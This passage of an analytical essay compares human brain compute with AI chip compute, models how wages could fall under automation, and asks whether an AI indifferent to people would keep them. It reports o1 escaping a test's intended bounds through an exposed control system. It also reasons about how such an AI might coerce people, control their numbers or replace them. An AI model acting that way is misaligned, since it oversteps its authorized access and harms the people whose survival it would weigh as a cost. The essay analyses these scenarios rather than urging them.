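Restrepo multiplies the world's population by estimates of the brain's computing power to show how small labor's share could become. He gives two ranges, 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s on one page and 10^15 to 10^18 a few pages later. Carlsmith's range is 10^13 to 10^17, so both of Restrepo's ranges omit its lower part and extend ten times above its top. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15, eight billion people together have the equivalent of 8×10^24 FLOP/s.

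AI chips have much less computing power than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. These equivalents count 8-bit operations, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. An H100 does about 2×10^15 of them a second, so the chips sold could do about 4×10^22 a second. Restrepo's figure for the world's current compute, 10^21, is far out of date.

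People therefore had about 200 times as much compute as AI at the end of 2025. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Li found, AI would catch up in ln(200) / ln(2.6), or about five and a half years.

That growth may not last. Companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Chips give about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so compute can keep growing 2.6-fold a year only if spending rises by about 75 percent a year. At that rate, spending would reach about $16 trillion in 2031 and, by 2036, more than twice the world's current output. The last column of the table assumes instead that spending stays at its 2026 level and that no chips wear out.

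| Brain-equivalent FLOP/s | FLOP/s of 8 billion people | Multiple of AI compute, end of 2025 | AI passes people, 2.6-fold growth | AI passes people, flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8×10^22 | 2 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10^15 | 8×10^24 | 200 | 2031 | 2036 |
| 10^17 | 8×10^26 | 20,000 | 2036 | 2047 |
| 10^18, Restrepo's highest | 8×10^27 | 200,000 | 2038 | 2053 |

Counting 16-bit operations would halve AI's total and delay the dates in the fourth column by about nine months. Counting only the hours people work would bring the dates forward by more than two years, if AI's chips stayed busy, because about 3.5 billion workers with 40-hour weeks put in a tenth as many hours as eight billion brains running nonstop.

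In Restrepo's model, once software can do all the work, labor's share of income can't exceed people's share of all compute. People's share of compute would be half when AI chips matched the total for human brains, and less than 1 percent five years later if compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^13 FLOP/s, AI chips have already passed that point, but people still earn a large share of the world's income because software can't yet do all the work.

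How suddenly wages might fall therefore also depends on how much compute the brain uses. If the 10^13 estimate is right, the world already has plenty of chips and lacks only the software, so wages could drop abruptly when it arrives. If the 10^17 estimate is right, chips will stay scarce for a decade or more after the software exists, and people will have more time to adjust.

### What happens to the ceiling when chips get cheaper

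An H100 does about 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s and rents for about $2 an hour. A person could therefore earn at most about $2 an hour if replacing them takes 10^15 FLOP/s, $200 if it takes 10^17, and $0.02 if it takes 10^13.

The brain's compute is only a rough substitute for the compute-equivalent in Restrepo's model. Software might do a bookkeeper's work with much less compute than the bookkeeper's brain uses, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. Restrepo assumes that *α*, the compute needed to do the work, eventually stops falling. The 13-fold yearly drop in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score suggests that it is still falling quickly.

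His model also takes the growth of compute as given. It leaves out the cost of building chips and assumes each unit of compute adds as much output as the last, so the price of compute settles at *A*. In a real economy, builders keep adding chips while they make a profit, as in the letter writer's case. If each extra chip is worth less than the one before, the price of compute falls to its production cost, and the ceiling on wages falls with it. If extra chips never lose value, the profits pay for more chips and the economy grows explosively, as in Byrnes's trilemma.

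Google's TPU v6e is about as fast as an H100 but costs Google about 42 cents an hour. If everyone could get computing at that price, the $2 ceiling would drop to 42 cents. If chips also improved to give 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, the ceiling would fall by a third a year. At that rate, even the $200 ceiling would drop below $14.25, the minimum wage that Byrnes used, in about seven years.

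For now, demand is raising the price of computing. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will make the most capable models more expensive, while ordinary users switch to smaller ones. Such a shortage raises the ceiling on the value of human work for as long as it lasts.

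Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can keep growing as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in ordinary microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. AI chips have avoided this slowdown so far, but Thompson and colleagues argue that they face the same physical limits. They also cite a computer vision study which found that people would remain cheaper than machines for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This evidence is weaker now because the cost of some AI results is falling much faster than that.

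### Food and land

The thought experiment about a zone without AI works only if people and compute are the only scarce resources. Restrepo concedes that if production also needs other scarce resources, the people in the zone have to compete for them with the rest of the economy. For example, a farming village that did not use AI would still have to pay market rent for its fields.

Adding land to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose output is

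*Y* = *R*^0.8 × *T*^0.2

where *R* is the combined compute of machines and people and *T* is land. If *R* grows tenfold and the amount of land stays the same, output grows 6.3-fold. Each unit of compute then adds 37 percent less than before, so wages fall by 37 percent. Rent takes a fixed share of output, so it rises 6.3-fold. An hour's pay now rents a tenth as much land. A worker who could once rent enough land to grow a year's food could now rent enough for about five weeks.

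Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, though this is easier to imagine for energy. A second reply is that even if AI didn't expand the supply, the total of wages and income from land would still rise, and people own the land. But a higher total wouldn't help the many workers who own no land.

Better technology could help workers who own no land. Restrepo extends the model so that compute can be used for science, and technology then keeps improving as compute grows. His equations imply that wages rise as technology improves, even though labor's share of income still falls toward zero. If compute grew by 10 percent a year, for example, technology might improve by 5 percent and output grow by 15. In the version with land, wages would still rise by about 3 percent a year. Each year, these workers could buy more of most things, but the amount of land they could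 rent would shrink by about a tenth. Whether they ate better would depend on how much AI could raise crop yields.

Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about materials such as rare earth minerals, which human labor can't easily replace. They add that demand changes as people get richer. In Restrepo's model, a society that is twice as rich wants twice as much of everything, but in practice people spend a growing share of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment. That could help workers if humans still did that work best.

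### Physical work

Robots may need far more compute than office software. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that logic and arithmetic are easy for computers, but seeing, walking and handling objects, which people find easy, are hard for them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model by separating mental work from physical work.

Restrepo's version already allows different jobs to need different amounts of compute, so if physical work needs a lot, that only delays the outcome. Bara reaches a different outcome by assuming either that total compute stops growing or that no amount of compute can do some essential physical job. People keep that work in either case, and in the second case labor's share of income can settle at a positive level. If physical work accounts for half of output in the standard formula Bara uses, workers keep half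 of all income forever. Similarly, if the engineering software in the bookkeeping example never arrived, engineers' pay would keep rising as compute grew.

Bara's numerical example assumes that an hour of mental work takes 10^14 FLOP, an hour of physical work takes 10^21, and compute grows 22 percent a year. Machines then take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. But the calculation mixes up units. It starts from 10^22 FLOP a year, while the estimate it cites for the world's AI compute is 10^22 FLOP a second. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the starting figure should be about 30 million times higher. With that correction, there is already enough compute for all the mental work, and there would be enough for the physical work after about six years instead of 92.

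The example also covers only about 500,000 workers. For 3.5 billion workers, the corrected wait is about 50 years at Bara's growth rate, or about ten if compute grows 2.6-fold a year. So physical work could support wages for years after office work has disappeared, though probably not for a century.

The assumption that some physical work will always be beyond machines is harder to defend. Bara suggests that limits on energy or reaction time might prevent machines from doing such work. But human bodies already do it on about 100 watts, so it is physically possible. Engineers might still take a long time to build hands as good and as cheap as a person's.

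### If some tasks are always too hard

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens to wages on the way to full automation. They break jobs into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's face, and rank them by how much compute a machine needs to do each one. People can do all of the tasks, while machines can do only those below a compute limit that rises steadily.

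Automation raises wages at first, because machines make the tasks that remain for people more valuable. It also crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers wages and eventually outweighs the gain. People lose their scarcity value before machines can do everything. If machines can do ten times as much work as people, this happens once they can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, because people then supply one-eleventh of all work, which matches the share of tasks that only they can do. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent.

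Investment can delay the drop in wages, because adding machines makes people scarce again relative to machines. Wages therefore depend on a race between automating tasks and building machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | How hard tasks get | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit | Rise forever, at about the pace of the past century |
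| Baseline AGI | Upper limit, reached in 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Upper limit, reached in 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks fall quickly, but some are always too hard | Collapse, then recover and rise with output |

Wages eventually collapse unless task difficulty has no upper limit and there are enough very hard tasks. If there is a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, no matter how much people save and invest.

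The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is largely consistent with Restrepo's result. The wage first rises with automation, then falls from its peak, like the engineers' drop from 10 to 1, and ends where it was before any automation. In both models, people end up earning what it would cost to have machines do their work.

Korinek and Suh expect an upper limit on the difficulty of human work because the brain's computing power is finite, citing Carlsmith. This is a good argument if difficulty is the only thing that keeps machines from doing a job. The limit would be higher if the brain's computing power were 10^17 FLOP/s rather than 10^13, but machines would still reach it if compute kept growing.

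People might also decide to keep machines out of some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. They also find that slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but society would give up a growing share of its possible output.

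## Would an AI that did not care about people keep them for their thinking?

A society can reserve jobs such as priest and judge for humans only while it makes its own rules. In a market, people own their property and their time, and anyone who wants their work has to pay for it. An AI powerful enough to ignore the law could take what it wanted. People's survival would then depend on whether the AI got more of what it wanted with them than without them.

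The brain's efficiency would give such an AI a reason to keep people only if four premises were all true:

1. The AI wants more thinking than its machines can supply.
2. People supply that thinking at a lower total cost than extra machines would.
3. The AI can't make a cheaper substitute for people.
4. The AI gets the benefit only if people stay alive and reasonably free.

### How much thinking would it want?

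Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), argues that a powerful AI would rarely decide it had enough of anything. Companies that train models to solve hard problems also train them to persist. His example is a hacking test in which the program that OpenAI's o1 model had to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control system that someone had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the secret answer. He adds that a company whose AI was too easygoing to solve hard problems would replace it with a more profitable one.

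If Yudkowsky is right, the AI would have a use for more thinking, but also for more energy and land, both of which people use. An AI with modest goals would be less of a threat, but it would have little use for the extra thinking eight billion people could do.

People could add a lot of thinking at first. On the central estimate of the brain's computing power, human brains together had about 200 times as much compute as all AI chips at the end of 2025. AI's total would pass theirs between 2031 and 2036, depending on how fast it grows. But the comparison exaggerates what an AI could get from people, because much of a brain is always busy with seeing, moving and running the body, while an AI can switch a chip from designing proteins to designing bridges in a moment.

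### The cost of a whole person

A person's body uses 100 watts day and night, so even someone who did useful thinking for 12 hours a day, far more than most people could manage, would use 200 watt-hours for each hour of thinking.

Growing the person's food takes much more energy than the food contains, although most of that energy is free sunlight. The world has about 2,000 square meters of cropland per person. If a solar farm averages 10 watts per square meter, that much land could produce 20,000 watts, enough to run about 11 of Nvidia's H100 chips, including their share of a data center's power use. Each chip does about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the central estimate for a human brain, so the land that feeds one person could power about 11 machines with the computing power of a brain.

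If a brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, the person does about nine times as much computing as the H100s. But the same land could power four of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which together peak at 1.4×10^17 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. An AI could feed people on less land by growing only the most productive crops, and it would have to build the chips and solar panels. It also wouldn't need to choose between farms and solar panels while it had plenty of empty desert.

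Raising a person takes about 20 years, so a child born today would start work around 2046. If chips' energy efficiency kept improving by 40 percent a year, it would reach the estimated limit for silicon, about 270 times Rubin's efficiency in 4-bit arithmetic, before then. An AI might therefore find it worthwhile to use existing adults but not to raise more children.

People could also resist. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that each additional person makes a population harder to monitor and raises the risk of sabotage. Even a small risk could outweigh the energy savings. Suppose keeping people saves the AI 1 percent of its energy each year, but carries a one in a thousand chance each year of a revolt in which it loses a century's worth of energy. The expected annual loss is a tenth of a year's energy, ten times the saving.

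### Ten bits a second

An AI would also have to get the thinking out of people's heads. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so this is about 10 bits a second. Speech at a pace comfortable for listeners carries 13. Tasks that involve little movement give similar results, so the limit doesn't seem to be in the fingers or the mouth. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorized a long string of ones and zeros took in only 5. Some activities are faster, such as reading, at 28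 to 45 bits a second, but the senses take in about a billion.

If all eight billion people typed at once, they would produce about 10 gigabytes a second. One Rubin chip reads more than 2,000 times as much from its memory each second. People also take in information slowly, which makes it hard to give them a problem to work on. At the reading rates that Zheng and Meister list, reading 100,000 words of background would take three to five hours. People who work together have to explain their findings to one another just as slowly, while copies of an AI can exchange whole files.

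The slow rate at which people take in and give out information doesn't make their thinking worthless, because a short answer can be very valuable. Picking one research idea out of a thousand takes only 10 bits. If someone thought for a year and then named the right one, the second they took to say it wouldn't matter. The slow rate matters most for work that requires a lot of input or output.

Brain implants might help people communicate with AI faster. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for this. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work as well as an implant. Jiang (2026) is more cautious in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, because the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies. A faster stream of plans or meanings could exist inside the brain,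 but nobody knows how fast it would be.

Jiang expects that adding electrodes will reduce errors, but that the gains will eventually shrink. An implant can pick up words that a person is only considering or has decided not to say, so the person has to confirm which ones they mean. An AI that didn't care about consent could skip this step, but it would then have to work out which signals were the person's conclusions.

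### Other kinds of AI as a substitute

Even if people used less energy to think than today's machines, the AI could look for something more efficient than people. Better chips are the obvious candidate, and on the central estimate they will probably match the brain's efficiency by the mid-2040s.

People might still be useful because they think differently from the AI. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligent AI could get more variety by designing many different AI minds, which would also use less energy than people. It gives chess as an example of how human help can stop being useful. A person and an AI playing together beat a person alone, but lose to the AI alone.

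The reply is convincing for an AI that can design new minds at will. It is less convincing for the near future, because a few companies make the leading models and train them on much of the same text. These models may share blind spots that people could notice. But an AI that wanted people only to catch its mistakes would need only a small, varied group of the world's eight billion.

### Neurons without people

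Another possible substitute is living neurons. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a computer called the CL1, in which human neurons grown from stem cells live on a grid of electrodes. The electrodes send the cells information by stimulating them, and record their spikes as the response.

Some of the results are impressive for such small networks. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared cultures of about a million cells with three standard machine-learning algorithms at a simplified version of the video game Pong. The algorithms got 70 rallies to learn from, about as many as a culture played in a 20-minute session. The cultures played better, which shows that they learned more from the same number of examples, but it doesn't show that they used less energy. A computer can also simulate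 thousands of rallies in the time a culture takes to play one.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, used CL1s for a simpler task. Cultures of up to 200,000 neurons controlled a character that had to find food on a six-by-six grid. At each step, electrical pulses indicated whether the food's smell was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The researchers tried about 1,300 ways of delivering the pulses over 4,000 hours. With the best 1 percent of these, the cultures chose the correct move 39 percent of the time in the first round and 53 percent in the fifth, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

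The cultures scored 18 to 25 percent higher than an artificial neural network with the same amount of practice, and the network needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. But the network had only eight units in its hidden layer and started with no training. A programmer could solve most of the task with one rule: turn toward the smell and otherwise go forward. Cortical Labs, which sells the computers, took part in both studies.

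Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1s over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, slightly more than a human brain uses. A brain has 86 billion neurons and a CL1 has 200,000, so the CL1 uses about 500,000 times as much power per neuron. At the brain's rate, the CL1's neurons would need only about 50 millionths of a watt, so almost all of its power must go to electronics and life support. Matching the brain's number of neurons would take 430,000 CL1s and about 10 megawatts. Larger cultures could share pumps and heaters, so a different design could use less power per neuron.

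*Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional computers, also concludes that life support offsets the low power use of living tissue. It adds that no two pieces of tissue are identical and that there are too few electrodes for the neurons. The chips in Zhou and colleagues' study had 60 electrodes, or about one for every 3,300 neurons in the largest cultures.

In August 2026, a rack of 20 CL1s started running in Singapore. NUS Medicine (2026), which grows the cells, says the technology could expand AI capacity using much less power. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons* reports that the rack draws 800 to 1,000 watts and its cells last up to six months, but that nobody has published how much work it does per watt. Cortical Labs' chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, says the technology is "not meant to replace traditional silicon", according to ACS's *This Melbourne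 data centre runs on human brain cells*. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) says it is years or decades away from competing with mainstream chips.

For now, a human body is a far better life-support system for neurons than any laboratory has built. It keeps 86 billion of them alive for decades, and the rest of the body uses only about 80 watts. But if engineers learned to do this as well as a body does, an AI that valued neurons for their efficiency would have a reason to grow brain tissue instead of keeping people. The tissue couldn't revolt, and it wouldn't need a house or a 20-year upbringing. Zhou and colleagues' cultures matured on the chip for 60 days before the tests began.

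### What trade theory leaves out

Some people expect an AI to trade with people instead of harming them, because both sides would gain. In Yudkowsky's example, a country called Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make the hot dogs and buns it wants, but only 25 if it trades with a less productive country, Sylvania.

The trade therefore saves Freedonia one hour. Freedonia would do better to seize Sylvania's land if that saved two hours. The theory of comparative advantage does not rule this out, because it assumes that everyone's labor will continue to exist. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the land was worth more to the settlers than trade with the people who lived on it.

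Yudkowsky also explains why it wouldn't be enough for people to offer something useful. The billionaire Bernard Arnault wouldn't pay you $77 for a cookie if he could get one cheaper elsewhere, even if the cookie were worth more than that to him. The same limit applies to the letter writer's pay, and it would apply to people's survival. If machines could do the work with almost the same resources, keeping people would be worth almost nothing to the AI.

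### What people could offer

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, is more optimistic. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) disputes the common argument that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. Grace thinks the argument mistakes why we don't trade with them, since ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects or finding leaks inside walls. A colony of a million eats about $3 worth of sugar a day, and Grace guesses that it would clean a small cafeteria's floor for $5. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

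Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, so we can't, for example, offer them honey to leave the house. An AI could talk to people, and 10 bits a second is plenty for making a deal. Grace also points out that someone with no skills can still be worth paying to get out of the way if fighting them would cost more.

This is a good reason not to assume that weak creatures are useless. But communication also makes threats possible. You can't force ants to clean a floor because they wouldn't understand the order, but an AI could tell people what to do and punish them if they refused. Paying people to get out of the way makes sense only while removing them by force would take more resources, and force would take fewer as the AI grew stronger. Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything people can, though not necessarily as soon as it becomes powerful.

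The LessWrong essay about work in rainforests argues that people are also worth keeping because they look after themselves in places where robots need constant maintenance. It concludes that human workers would be orders of magnitude cheaper than similarly versatile robots in many harsh environments. The essay is explicitly speculative and gives no figures, but the point about maintenance is reasonable for today's robots.

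An AI would need workers in the rainforest only if it wanted something there that it couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Even then, the argument would apply to any worker that can repair itself, including animals or machines the AI might design for the job.

The essay also argues that people fill countless small and changing roles, such as solving one town's peculiar plumbing problems, and that an AI would use fewer resources by leaving these to people than by learning them all. But most of these roles exist because other people want the work done. An AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to keep a plumber for a town it didn't need. The essay's suggestion that an AI could use people as sensors is stronger, because people are already everywhere and notice unexpected things. But the AI would need them only until it had enough cameras and robots of its own.

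### Alive, but not free

Even an AI that needed living people might not leave them free. A. Nobody imagines an AI that keeps people as emergency caretakers, because a solar storm or an electromagnetic pulse could disable its machines without harming human brains. The caretakers' work would be valuable because it didn't depend on electronics, even if they used more energy than a machine. A. Nobody thinks the scenario is unlikely, since the AI could probably design better backups.

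In this scenario, the AI keeps as few people as possible and controls whether they have children. It also keeps them comfortable, because contented people are less likely to rebel and will want to repair a system that provides everything they have. A. Nobody adds that altering people too much to make them obedient might ruin the flexible thinking the AI needed in an emergency.

An AI that needed people to think well could have a reason to treat them well, because it can't easily tell whether someone is thinking as hard as they can, and threats may not help them have better ideas. But this is a reason to keep people comfortable and motivated, not to let them choose how to live. The premise about freedom therefore has the weakest support of the four, even if people remain useful.

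### Depending on people

At first, an AI would need people to keep its hardware running, which is more basic than needing their thinking. Its chips run on electricity, and people operate the power plants and repair the lines after storms. They also mine copper, refine silicon, drive trucks and replace broken servers. If everyone stopped working, much of the grid would soon fail. A data center with its own power supply would last longer, but it would eventually run out of spare parts.

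If only people can repair the power grid, the AI has a stronger reason to keep them than the efficiency of their thinking. Without them it could lose the electricity it runs on, whereas replacing slightly more efficient human thinking with chips would only use a little more energy. A human worker might use ten times as much energy as a suitable robot, but the AI would still need the worker until that robot existed.

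The AI would also need many more people than those doing these jobs. Power engineers need food, homes and doctors, and the people who provide these need the same. As long as an AI depended on today's industries, it would have a reason to leave much of the ordinary economy running. This dependence would also give people some power over it, because they could refuse to work.

However, this dependence would also give the AI a reason to replace people, and people might help it do so. Companies already want robots that can work in mines, factories and warehouses, so an AI could encourage them to build more. The dependence would end completely once machines could supply everything they needed, including more machines. Robots that could do 95 percent of the jobs wouldn't be enough, because the remaining jobs might include one that a chip factory can't do without. But the number of people the AI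 needed would fall long before it reached zero. The dependence also wouldn't protect people from an AI that underestimated how much it needed them and acted too soon.

### Which reasons would end first

All the dates in the table assume that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s and that AI has software good enough to do people's thinking. The chip dates also assume that efficiency keeps rising by 20 to 40 percent a year.

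| Reason to keep people | What would end it | Rough date |
|---|---|---|
| They think on less energy, counting the whole body | Chips match a 100-watt person | Already past in 4-bit arithmetic, 2031 to 2035 in 16-bit |
| They think on less energy, counting only the brain | Chips match a 20-watt brain | 2029 to the mid-2040s |
| They add a lot to the total amount of thinking | AI chips have far more compute than all brains | Some years after the totals match, in 2031 to 2036 |
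| They do essential physical work | Machines can run and rebuild their own supply chain | No good estimate |
| They are a backup if electronics fail | The AI builds a cheaper or safer backup | No good estimate |

If these dates are right, people's energy advantage in thinking will probably end before an AI can do without their physical work. The order could reverse if a brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, because chips might then not match its energy efficiency until the 2040s or later, and robots that can do the physical work could arrive first.

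The corrected version of Bara's example suggests that there could be enough compute for the world's physical work in about ten years. But Bara assumed the amount of compute needed for an hour of that work, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to build the robots, so it is not a forecast of when an AI could do without people.

An AI might also spare people for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, such as caring about them a little, finding them interesting, or keeping a promise. Sparing them could take relatively little energy, because eight billion bodies at 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, or about 0.0005 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky makes the same calculation but replies that being able to spare people easily does not give an AI a reason to do it, just as the billionaire Bernard Arnault could easily afford to give you $77 but won't unless he wants to.
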